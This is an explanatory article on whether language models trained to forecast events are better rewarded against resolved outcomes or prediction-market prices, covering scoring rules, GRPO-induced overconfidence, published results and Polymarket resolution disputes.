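# Market prices or resolved outcomes as training targets for calibrated forecasting models

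## Forecasts, market prices and how a model is rewarded for a probability

Event forecasting means estimating the probability of something that has not happened yet, such as a candidate's victory or the collapse of a ceasefire before July. Researchers now train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to do this. The model reads a yes-or-no question, usually with some recent news, writes out its reasoning and then gives a probability between 0 and 1. Training compares this forecast with another number, called the training target. The target can be the resolved outcome, meaning what actually happened, or the price at which traders on a prediction market were betting on the event when the model made its forecast. Researchers disagree about which target is better, and some use both.

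The model's forecast is q, the market price is m, and the outcome is y, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. The true probability, p, is the chance of the event given the information the model has, and nobody observes it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a die, where the chance of a six is 1/6 but a single roll is recorded only as 0 or 1. We can work out p for a die by counting its faces, but an election has nothing comparable to count.

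### One contract from opening to settlement

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell binary contracts, each of which pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. One heavily traded example was a contract on whether Donald Trump would win the 2024 US presidential election. It was listed on Polymarket, an exchange that settles trades on a blockchain, and trading in its Yes shares totaled about $818 million, according to *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026).

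A Polymarket contract opens without a price. According to Polymarket's documentation, the first price appears when a bid for Yes and a bid for No add up to a dollar. If one trader bids $0.60 for a Yes share and another bids $0.40 for a No share, the exchange turns their dollar into one share of each. After that, the price is whatever traders will accept. The site displays the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask, so a bid of $0.34 and an ask of $0.40 show as $0.37. If the gap is wider than ten cents, it shows the last trade instead. The value of m therefore depends partly on the site's display convention, and a researcher who copies it from the screen may be copying a price at which nobody could have traded.

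Trump was the betting favorite at all but two points of 2024, in May and in September, according to *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (2025). In *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the price history of the contract on a Trump win from individual trades and find that a Yes share traded at $0.62 on 17 October. A week before the vote, the price was $0.667. Trump won and the contract settled at $1, so a share bought at the October price made a profit of $0.38.

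To settle a market on Polymarket, anyone may propose a result by posting a bond, typically $750, and others have two hours to dispute it. Repeated disputes end in a vote among holders of a separate token. Disputes are rare. Jia and colleagues count 4,334 of them against more than 2.1 million proposals, about 0.2%, so for most purposes y is an accurate record of what happened.

A trader who puts the chance of Yes at b expects to gain b − 0.62 dollars on each Yes share bought at 62 cents, and so buys Yes when b is above the price and No when it is below. If all traders held the same belief, only a price equal to that belief would leave no profitable trade, which would justify reading 62 cents as 62%. But traders disagree, which is largely why they trade, so it is not obvious how to interpret the price.

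### The price and the traders' beliefs

The economist Charles Manski gave the first formal answer in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2005). He assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected winnings, and that each has a fixed budget that does not depend on their belief. Each trader stakes the whole budget on whichever side they think is underpriced. Let m be the price of a Yes share and s the fraction of all money that goes to Yes. Per dollar of total budget, traders buy s/m Yes shares and (1 − s)/(1 − m) No shares. Every Yes share has a matching No share, so these amounts must be equal, which gives s = m. A price of 0.62 therefore means that 62% of the money belongs to people who think the chance is above 0.62, but we can't tell from the price how far above. The traders' average belief can lie anywhere between m² and 2m − m², or between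 0.38 and 0.86 at a price of 0.62. At a price of 0.95, the range shrinks to between 0.90 and just under 1.

Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006) that people do not bet all or nothing. They instead model a trader with logarithmic utility, for whom each further dollar matters less. At price m, a trader with wealth w and belief b buys w(b − m)/(m(1 − m)) Yes shares. This number grows in proportion to the trader's disagreement with the price, and a negative number means the trader sells. Purchases and sales must balance, which happens only when m equals the wealth-weighted average of beliefs.

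If traders have other attitudes to risk, the price differs from their average belief, though usually not by much. When beliefs are spread evenly over ten percentage points, the gap is typically no more than one point. It widens when beliefs are more scattered and when the price is close to 0 or 1. Traders with little aversion to risk move prices toward 0.5. This is one proposed cause of the favorite-longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes trade too high and likely ones too low.

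Wolfers and Zitzewitz also compared prices with beliefs using data from the 2004 election. On its eve, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost $0.55, and polls found that 62% of the public thought he was the likelier winner. They fitted a range of belief distributions and utility functions to those two figures and got average beliefs between 0.542 and 0.586, with the largest gap from the price under Manski's assumptions. They acknowledge that this is an easy test, because the theory predicts the smallest gaps when prices are near 0.5. A free football contest in which players had stated 1.4 million probabilities provided a better test. Market prices on the same games were close to the average stated belief, and where the two differed, the prices were more extreme.

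By the final version of his paper, Manski had accepted the logarithmic case. He concludes there that price depends jointly on beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk, and that loose talk of "market probabilities" is dangerous. The remaining disagreement is about the size of the gap, which the evidence above suggests is small for mid-range prices and less certain at the extremes.

For training a model, the distance between m and p matters more than whether m matches the average belief. *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that a price can be an excellent predictor without being an average of opinions. A wealth-weighted price could predict better than a plain average of opinions if money has flowed to people who were right before.

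Trading records give some support for this. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, analyzed trades from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, during the 2024 campaign. The traders were 86% male and half were under 30, but those with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of their home zip codes. This fits an older hypothesis that a small group of active traders sets the price while the biases of casual bettors cancel out, but it does not establish that m equals p.

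Some of the crowd forecasts that researchers use are not prices. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, list the forecasting site Metaculus among prediction markets, but Metaculus rejects the label. Its users state probabilities instead of trading, and the site publishes their median, giving recent forecasts more weight. In the site's worked example, three users at 80%, 60% and 20% produce a community prediction of 60%. Manski's problem does not arise because users state their beliefs directly, but the site also lacks the profit motive that is supposed to correct a wrong price.

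### Calibration and accuracy

A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability q happen in a fraction q of cases. The same test applies to market prices. In *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, Qiu and Qiu (2026) call a price of 0.30 calibrated when about 30% of the contracts at that price eventually win. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so Trump's victory can neither confirm nor refute the single figure of 0.62 from 17 October.

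A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose 30 of 100 questions resolve yes. Someone who answers 0.30, the base rate, every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which 30 they will be. A better-informed forecaster might answer 0.50 on half the questions, 25 of which resolve yes, and 0.10 on the other half, 5 of which do. These forecasts are just as well calibrated, and they also show which questions are more likely to resolve yes.

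The usual summary measure is expected calibration error. One sorts the N forecasts into bins, often five percentage points wide, and compares the average forecast in each bin with the share of its events that happened:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |share of yes in bin k − average forecast in bin k|

where nₖ is the number of forecasts in bin k. Both forecasters in the example get a perfect zero. The measure is also noisy when bins are small. Among 20 events that each have a true chance of one half, the share that happens has a standard deviation of 0.11, so even a flawless forecaster will show some error.

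### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score measures accuracy by scoring each forecast as (q − y)² and averaging over questions, so lower is better. A forecaster who always says 0.5 gets 0.25. In the example above, the base-rate forecaster gets 0.21 and the better-informed one 0.17, a difference that calibration error does not measure. Market prices can also be well calibrated on events that are hard to predict, such as basketball games. Jia and colleagues tested Polymarket's pre-game prices on 1,136 contracts from the 2026 NBA season and found a calibration error of only 0.0275 with a Brier score of 0.2034.

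The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. The proof takes a few lines. The outcome is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so

E[(q − y)²] = p(q − 1)² + (1 − p)q²

= q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only (q − p)² depends on the forecast, and it reaches its minimum of zero when q = p. The remaining term, p(1 − p), comes from the randomness of the event, and no forecaster can remove it. For the die, this term is 5/36, or about 0.14.

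A small change can make a proper score improper. If the plain distance |q − y| replaces the square, the expected penalty becomes p + q(1 − 2p). When p is 0.62, this penalty keeps falling as q rises, so the score rewards exaggerating the forecast all the way to 1.

The log score is y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q), and higher is better. It is also proper, because its expected value has slope p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If a model forecasts 0.01 for an event that then happens, its Brier score is 0.98, just below the maximum of 1. Its log score is −4.6, and this falls without limit as q approaches zero, which is why Levy capped the penalty at −5 in training.

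A proper scoring rule favors the honest forecast on average, but a single outcome can reward the wrong one. Someone who gives a six on a fair die a probability of 0 will score better than someone who gives the correct 1/6 on about five rolls out of six. Crane and Strumpf scored daily forecasts of the 2024 presidential race, and the four markets without betting caps got Brier scores of 0.166 to 0.185, against 0.241 to 0.252 for three poll-based models (lower is better). But all of those daily scores depend on the same election result. If Kamala Harris had won, the forecasters who gave Trump higher chances would have scored worse, on the same evidence. Crane and Strumpf's results for individual states and Senate races add some evidence, though races in the same election year tend to move together.

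Exaggerating probabilities does hurt forecasters over many questions. The football contest that Wolfers and Zitzewitz studied awarded 100 − 400(y − q)² points per game, a rescaled Brier score. About 40% of players answered 0 or 1 in at least a tenth of their games, but only 5% of the players who finished in the top twentieth did so. Two mock entrants that copied market prices came seventh and ninth out of almost 2,000.

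### One training step

To turn a score into learning, researchers often use GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The version in Levy's experiments works as follows. The model answers the same question 16 times, and since it picks its words partly at random, the answers differ. Each contains some reasoning and then a number from 0 to 100 in a marked place. A program extracts the number, converts it to a probability and computes a reward r, for instance the negative squared distance from the target. It then computes each answer's advantage:

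A = (r − group's mean reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes the text of answers with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely. The reasoning gets credit or blame along with the number, and the model needs no demonstration of a good forecast, only some spread among its own. (The division by the standard deviation looks harmless, but it can hurt calibration when outcomes are noisy.)

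Take the Trump contract on 17 October, with m = 0.62, and suppose for brevity that a model gives only four answers. These are the advantages under each possible target:

| Forecast q | Target y = 1 (Trump wins) | Target y = 0 (Trump loses) | Target m = 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −1.50 | +1.21 | −1.36 |
| 0.55 | −0.14 | +0.40 | +0.83 |
| 0.62 | +0.37 | −0.07 | +1.08 |
| 0.80 | +1.27 | −1.54 | −0.55 |

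With the outcome as target, the strongest push goes to 0.80 or to 0.40, depending on who wins, and it cannot come before November. With the price as target, the push goes to 0.62 on the same day, and it would go there even if the traders were badly wrong. The two rewards differ by one letter:

Outcome reward: −(q − y)²

Price reward: −(q − m)²

Averaged over possible outcomes, the outcome reward is highest when the forecast q equals the true probability p, but any single outcome y arrives late and is a very noisy sign of p. The price reward is available immediately, and on every question it is highest when q equals the market price m, however far m is from p. The dispute is about whether the noise and delay in y or the error in m does more damage to a forecasting model.

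## The case for rewarding models only against resolved outcomes

Researchers who train only on outcomes accept the noise and the delay because the outcome is the one target that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes the passage of time as free supervision, since events settle a question and nobody has to annotate it. The paper contrasts this with using one language model to grade another. A grader with the same information as the model it grades can pass on its own biases, whereas an outcome contains information that did not exist when the model made its forecast. Market prices also lack that later information. They summarize what traders believed at the time, so they cannot correct a mistake the traders all shared.

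*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) raises a different objection to using probability estimates as targets. Good estimates must exist before training begins, and a model rewarded for reproducing them has little opportunity to become more precise than they are.

Outcomes are also available for questions that no market covers. Bereket and Leskovec trained a model to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a cell, which a laboratory can test but no exchange lists. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, generated about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister on 17 July 2025. Their model, OpenForecaster, must give both an answer and a probability, so the training data need neither a list of options nor a price for each.

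The mathematical part of the case is that the expected Brier score is provably best when the forecast q equals the true probability p. The proof doesn't involve the market price m, so an error by the crowd can't move the optimum. But single outcomes are noisy, and Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that it takes many questions to tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. If the true probability is 0.7, the 70% forecast is better by only 0.01 in expected Brier score, while its score on a single question is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

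Researchers mostly train models on recently settled questions to avoid waiting for events. A language model's knowledge stops at some date, so the model still has to forecast the answer to a question settled after that date.

### Results from outcome-only training

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date between the market's opening and its scheduled close and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score against the outcome. In a second round of experiments, they added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from sources such as news articles.

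The model saw each question once, in chronological order. Repeated passes led to severe overfitting, because after one round of rewards the model had in effect learned what happened. Training on outcomes can therefore teach a model facts about particular events when the aim is to teach it judgment.

The test set contained 1,265 Polymarket questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. Turtel and colleagues removed questions whose news headlines gave away later events. They also kept only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed, which guards against bias from questions that resolve early. A question such as "Will the minister resign by December?" can resolve in June only if the answer is yes, so a sample of questions resolved by June contains too many yeses.

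Training lowered the Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190 and the calibration error from 0.089 to 0.062. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, got 0.202 and 0.093. The market's own prices were clearly more accurate than any of the models. The 0.190 comes from pooling seven forecasts per question, but pooling probably explains little of the gain, since another model trained on the same data and listed without pooling reached 0.192. Training on more than the first 10,000 questions may not have helped much either. A model trained on only those questions reached 0.199, and its 95% confidence interval (0.187 to 0.211) overlaps most of the pooled model's (0.178 to 0.203).

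In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues dropped market questions from training. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 5,120 machine-written questions, with the log score as the reward. On 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, the Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 and the calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. These results are the best evidence that the skill carries over to questions from another source. But a Brier score of 0.247 is barely better than answering 0.5 every time, so some of the improvement came from fixing a model that was bad at stating probabilities. Simple averaging doesn't explain the improvement, because taking the median of seven answers from the untrained model only lowered its score to 0.239.

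The forecasting company Mantic started from a stronger system. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, its March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines, describes training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?" Research agents first gather evidence on each question. The model then describes several scenarios for when the event might occur, each with a weight and a spread of possible dates, and a program combines these into a probability that the event occurs before the deadline.

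Mantic tested the model on questions from a Metaculus tournament held in the second quarter of 2025. It used the Metaculus baseline score, a rescaled log score that gives 0 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. Training raised the average from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. The increase means that the typical probability the model assigned to what actually happened (the geometric mean) rose from about 0.65 to 0.69. Without the research phase and the scenario tool, training added only 3 points, and the trained model never reached the score of the untrained model that had both. Outcome rewards seem to improve a model's use of evidence much more than they make up for missing evidence.

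Mantic's training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, well past the tournament, so some of the training material may have revealed how test questions turned out. The 2025 Polymarket experiment ruled this out with a strict chronological split.

The scarcity of outcomes is less severe if one outcome can score several forecasts. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a model search for news and forecast the same event on several dates before it resolved, which turned 1,028 Polymarket events into 3,965 training tasks. Many events had more than two possible results, so the Brier score adds up the squared errors over all options and can reach 2. On later events, training on several dates lowered the score from 0.731 to 0.626, while training on one date per event lowered it to 0.668. The advantage was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. However, all the tasks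 from one event share the same outcome, so a surprising result affects all of its forecasts at once.

Ye and colleagues also measured how much of the improvement came from better searching and how much from better judgment. Giving the same model the articles found by the trained system instead of those found by the untrained one improved its Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016, depending on which model read them. Keeping the articles the same and replacing the untrained reader with the trained one improved the score by about 0.06. Most of the gain therefore came from better judgment in turning evidence into a probability.

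### Why standard GRPO makes forecasts too extreme

The main failure of outcome training has been overconfidence, and much of it comes from the way GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose that the true probability is 0.8 and the model gives two answers, 0.9 and 0.7. Both are off by 0.1, so a good training method should favor neither. If the event happens, the Brier rewards are −0.01 for 0.9 and −0.09 for 0.7. The mean is −0.05, which gives 0.9 a raw advantage of +0.04. If the event does not happen, the rewards are −0.81 and −0.49, and 0.9 has a raw advantage of −0.16. The gain is four times as likely as the loss but only a quarter of its size, so the two cancel:

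0.8 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.16 = 0

The standard deviation of the two rewards is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.16 if it does not. Dividing by it makes the gain and the loss equally large, although the gain is still four times as likely:

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = +0.6

| Advantage of answering 0.9 | Event happens (chance 0.8) | Event does not happen (chance 0.2) | Expected push toward 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
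| Raw | +0.04 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Divided by standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

The upward push continues past 0.9. With two answers, the division preserves only which one came closer to the outcome, and the higher one comes closer whenever the event happens. If the model's answers are 0.99 and 0.9, the expected raw advantage of 0.99 is −0.013, which correctly discourages it. After the division it is +0.6 again. The same fault makes the plain distance |q − y| an improper score, since the most extreme forecast on the likelier side is most often the closest to the outcome.

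A price target of 0.8 does not cause this problem. The answers 0.9 and 0.7 both get a reward of −0.01, so neither has an advantage. If the answers are 0.9 and 0.8, then 0.8 wins every time. The target for a given question is a fixed number, so the division can make the update larger or smaller but cannot change which answer it favors. (Prices do vary between questions that look alike to the model, and in that case the division draws pairs of answers toward the median price instead of the mean. The two are usually close. For a yes-or-no outcome with a chance of 0.8, by contrast, the mean is 0.8 and the median is 1.)

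Larger groups need a more general formula. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the model's rewards if the event happens, and σ₀ the standard deviation if it does not. Ye and colleagues show that in a large group, the divided update behaves as if the true probability were

p̃ = (p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀)

The formula gives the right answer, p̃ = p, only if the two standard deviations are equal. With the values above, 0.04 and 0.16, p̃ is 0.94, so training pushes a model whose forecasts are centered on the correct 0.8 toward 0.94.

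As the model moves, σ₁ and σ₀ change as well. If its forecasts lie close together around some value q, the ratio of σ₁ to σ₀ is roughly (1 − q)/q, for the Brier score and the log score alike. The formula then has a simple form in terms of odds, meaning the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not:

odds of p̃ = (odds of p) × (odds of q)

At q = 0.5 the odds are 1 and there is no distortion. At q = 0.8 the odds are 4, and since the true odds are also 4, the model moves toward odds of 16, or a probability of 0.94. From there it moves toward odds of 64, or about 0.98, and so on up to 1. The process ends at 0 or 1 unless p is exactly one half.

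Bereket and Leskovec observed this in an experiment where they knew the true probabilities. They created 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with a randomly chosen rate of yes answers, and trained a minimal model that could state any probability from 0.01 to 0.99. With standard GRPO and a log-score reward, the model predicted 0.99 for every category with a rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Two other common reinforcement learning methods that don't divide by the standard deviation also produced calibrated models.

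The gene experiment gave the same result with a real language model, whose calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Accuracy hardly differed, at 67% and 68%, because it depends only on whether each forecast is on the right side of 0.5.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a model on real forecasting questions with standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group. Afterward, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. In one case, the standard model reasoned that Donald Trump was unlikely to say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference and gave a probability of 0.000. Turtel and colleagues argue that an overconfident forecaster gets many small gains and a few very large losses,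 and that the division shrinks those losses, so training discourages overconfidence less. The shares do not measure miscalibration by themselves, since some Polymarket questions really are close to certain.

In the most direct test on real events, *AlphaBet*, Ye and colleagues trained the same model with and without the division, once with the Brier score as the reward and once with the log score. Both times, the division made both scores progressively worse, while the share of questions on which the model's top choice was correct stayed about the same. With the division, the forecasts became too extreme. By the formula, when a question has more than two possible results, the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one option to another, depending on the standard deviations.

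Mantic, Chandak and colleagues, and the two 2026 experiments by Turtel's group all leave out the division. The overconfidence is therefore not an argument against training on outcomes as such, although it arises only because outcomes are random. GRPO became popular for mathematics and programming, where a given answer is either right or wrong, so the problem does not arise in this form.

Even without the division, the model in the 2025 experiment sometimes switched between English and Chinese in mid-sentence or produced gibberish. For the larger training run, Turtel and colleagues added a scorer that reduced the reward for such text and could increase it for a good explanation. With these safeguards, 13.1% of forecasts fell in the two extreme ranges. The safeguards also made the reward depend partly on a judgment of the writing's quality, rather than on outcomes alone.

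### Different proper scores produce different forecasters

In theory, it should not matter which proper scoring rule serves as the reward. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested this by training gpt-oss-120b five times on the same 7,076 questions, with a different proper score each time. Besides the Brier and log scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual result by the length of the forecast vector (q, 1 − q), and two scores from the beta family, which concentrate the penalty on a chosen range of probabilities. Beta(2,8) emphasizes errors at low probabilities and Beta(8,8) errors near 0.5. These are the results on 965 further questions:

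| Reward in training | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

AUC is the chance that the model gave a higher forecast to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that did not. It depends only on how the model ranks events, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

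All five rewards helped, but Beta(8,8) left most of the calibration error in place. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, so many good forecasts are low. Beta(8,8) puts most of its weight near 0.5, so it does little to reward distinguishing 0.05 from 0.15. The main comparison used a single training run per reward, so the smaller differences in the table could be chance. Still, a proper score determines only where training would end with unlimited data and a perfect optimizer, and 200 training steps may stop well short of that.

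In the table, four of the five rewards cut the calibration error by about half or more, while AUC rose by at most 0.026. This suggests that the models became much better at choosing probabilities but only slightly better at telling which events would happen. The swapped-evidence test in *AlphaBet* also suggests this.

Practitioners disagree about which score to use. The model trained with the log score had the lowest calibration error in the table, but Mantic found training more stable with the Brier score, possibly because it limits the penalty for a single bad forecast. On open-ended questions, Chandak and colleagues found that a model trained with a Brier-type reward alone answered "Unknown" with a probability near zero about 40% of the time, because a correct guess made with low confidence earned almost no reward. Adding a bonus for correct answers reduced this to about 4%. The bonus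 does not depend on the stated probability, so reporting honest confidence in any given answer still earns the highest expected reward.

A reward computed from one outcome can also reinforce bad reasoning. Chandak and colleagues note that a model with a poor argument still has a good chance of being right on a yes-or-no question. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, raises the related concern that training updates may favor explanations that fit what happened over beliefs that the evidence supported at the time. The survey presents this as a possible mechanism and calls for controlled comparisons. The effect should average out if bad arguments lead to correct answers only as often as their quality warrants, but that again requires many questions.

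### Who writes the questions and judges the answers

An outcome does not depend on anyone's beliefs about the answer, though it does depend on which question people or models choose to ask, how they word it and what they count as yes.

Question topics differ a good deal between platforms. Citing earlier research, Chandak and colleagues report that Polymarket has disproportionately many questions about cryptocurrency prices, Metaculus about technology, Manifold (where people bet with play money) about users' personal lives, and Kalshi about sports. All of them overrepresent US politics. A model trained mostly on questions about bitcoin prices may learn little that helps it forecast a ceasefire.

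Machine-written questions avoid the platforms' biases but introduce others. Chandak and colleagues used about 248,000 articles from five outlets: *Forbes*, CNN, the *Hindustan Times*, Deutsche Welle and the *Irish Times*. One language model wrote about 745,000 candidate questions and another screened them, and 7% passed all the filters. Filtering was necessary because over 40% of the questions selected at one stage contained the answer in their own text, and training on unfiltered questions made the model worse. But the remaining questions are limited to what these outlets covered and what a model rated clear and relevant, and Chandak and colleagues acknowledge the resulting bias toward news.

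Bosse and colleagues built a similar system with research agents that search the live web, and kept 1,499 of about 14,000 questions. Regulation and policy made up 22.5% of the questions they kept, diplomacy over the war in Gaza 8.1%, and elections 1.9%. These proportions reflect the weeks in autumn 2025 when the system collected its news, and the decision to base some questions on S&P 500 companies.

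The way people phrase questions also affects how often the answer is yes. In Bosse and colleagues' set, 29.1% of questions resolved yes, close to the rate on Metaculus. In the tournament before the one Mantic used for testing, the rate was 18.8%, and answering 18.8% to every test question would have scored 22.3 points, almost half the trained model's score. A model can therefore earn reward by learning that question writers tend to ask about dramatic events that mostly don't happen. That knowledge is useful in forecasting tournaments, but it will mislead users who ask questions differently.

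Training on resolved outcomes also requires someone to determine what happened. In *Future-as-Label*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resolves each case using later news, and Turtel and colleagues discard those it cannot resolve with high confidence. They argue that its mistakes add noise but no systematic incentive, because it is not shown the forecasts, but they concede that the automated pipeline may introduce biases or gaps in coverage. For example, a ceasefire that partly holds might be discarded more often than one that clearly holds or collapses, which would give the forecasting model less practice on ambiguous cases.

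Bosse and colleagues measured how often automated judges make mistakes. Three AI agents resolved each of 1,499 questions, with a fourth as tiebreaker, and the three disagreed on 131. An experienced forecaster then checked a random 100 by hand and found four errors: two wrong answers and two questions that should have been thrown out. From this they estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%.

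Even purely random errors of this kind do more than add noise. If a judge reverses a fraction e of the answers, the share of yes labels among events with true probability p is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

and this becomes the forecast that a proper score rewards. Take e = 0.02, in line with the two reversed answers in 100. An event with a true probability of 0.62 gets a target of about 0.615, which hardly matters. For a probability of 0.99 the target is 0.97, so the model learns to expect failure three times as often as it should. The distortion pulls extreme forecasts toward the middle, in the same direction as the favorite-longshot bias in market prices.

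Human judges have more trouble with wording than with facts. In May 2026, Polymarket traders bet on whether Strategy, Michael Saylor's bitcoin-holding company, would sell any bitcoin by the end of the month. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but didn't disclose the sale until 1 June. According to Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026), the rules referred to the date of the sale, yet the proposed result was No, and it was No again after a dispute. Polymarket added a note that confirmation after the deadline did not count. Traders disputed the second result too, and the case went to a final review.

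A model that had given this sale a probability of 0.9 would get a Brier score of 0.01 if y records whether the company sold, but 0.81 if y records Polymarket's No resolution. In the second case, training would push the model away from a forecast that was right about the company and teach it how Polymarket's judges treat late disclosures.

Other disputes concern the meaning of a single word. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a market on a peace deal with Iran that stalled because the contract required a "permanent" peace and the parties had reached only an interim agreement. Traders in another market argued over whether a truce between Israel and the Lebanese government counted as a ceasefire with Hezbollah.

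The second case comes from Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of the token holders who vote on such disputes. Most are anonymous, and in most disputes the ten largest accounts cast more than half the votes. In over 300 disputes within a year, nearly one in five, at least one voter had bet on the result. The rules also penalize anyone who votes with the minority. The foundation that oversees the voting system says there is no credible evidence of manipulation and attributes the complaints to traders who lost money. Even if there was no manipulation, y in these cases depends partly on the voters' opinions, and sometimes those voters also helped set m by trading.

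Such votes are too rare to do much damage to a training set of 10,000 questions. They are probably a more serious problem in a set chosen for its political importance, where terms like "ceasefire" and "permanent" come up often. Bosse and colleagues estimate that Metaculus has had to annul around 8% of its questions.

None of this favors prices over outcomes, because a price exists only for questions an exchange has chosen to list, and traders who expect an odd ruling will price it in. Researchers can at least correct outcome labels. A researcher who disagrees with the ruling on Strategy can look up the company's filing, change y from 0 to 1 and train again, but nobody can recover the price traders would have set under a clearer rule.

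## The case for rewarding models for matching market prices

Levy argues for price targets in an Oxford thesis of October 2025, starting with the example of a fair die. The best forecast for rolling a six is 1/6, but an outcome reward doesn't rank that forecast first on any roll, because either 0 or 1 matches the result exactly. If the target is the true probability, 1/6 earns the highest reward on every roll.

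Nobody knows the true probability of an election result, so Levy uses the price in a heavily traded market instead. Levy justifies this with the efficient market hypothesis, a claim from financial economics that prices already reflect the available information. Levy also considers prediction markets the most accurate current source of calibrated forecasts.

Using prices as targets also lets researchers train on questions that are still open. No model can have memorized the answer to an open question, and a model can search the live web without finding the answer. Training on the outcomes of past events requires dated archives or some other way to block later news. With prices, researchers can also train on questions about very distant events, such as whether people will have traveled to Mars by 2030.

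### Scoring forecasts against a proxy

The Mars example comes from *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), which describes a way to score human forecasters before events resolve. An intelligence agency, for instance, can't wait years for outcomes before deciding which analyst to hire. The method replaces the outcome with a proxy, which is any number between 0 and 1 that is available now and statistically related to the true probability p.

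Let the proxy be the market price m, and let μ be its average over cases with the same true probability p. The expected penalty for a forecast q is

E[(q − m)²] = q² − 2qμ + E[m²]

= (q − μ)² + variance of m.

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when q = μ. An honest forecast therefore gets the best expected score exactly when μ = p, and Witkowski and colleagues call a proxy that meets this condition unbiased. Individual prices can still be wrong. If the true probability is 0.62 and the market price is 0.57 half the time and 0.67 the other half, a forecast of 0.62 still has the best expected score.

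An outcome is also an unbiased proxy, because it equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average is p. Its variance is p(1 − p), which is about 0.24 at p = 0.62, compared with 0.0025 for the price in the example. *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (2021) proves a general version of the result for all scores suited to forecasts of an average, including the Brier and log scores. An unbiased proxy preserves the expected ranking of any two forecasts, and if it varies less than the outcome, it also makes the comparison more precise.

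This argument depends on prices being unbiased in this sense, which is a stricter requirement than calibration, so a good calibration record doesn't prove that prices are safe targets. In the earlier example of 100 questions, 30 of which resolve yes, a market that priced every question at 0.30 would be perfectly calibrated. But a model trained on those prices would learn to answer 0.30 every time, even if it had evidence separating the likely events from the unlikely ones.

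Prices are unbiased if traders use all the information the model has and weigh it correctly. Traders may also have information the model lacks, which moves the price around p, but these movements average out. If the model uses something that traders overlook, however, rewarding it for matching prices trains it to ignore that information. Levy's argument relies on the efficient market hypothesis to rule this out.

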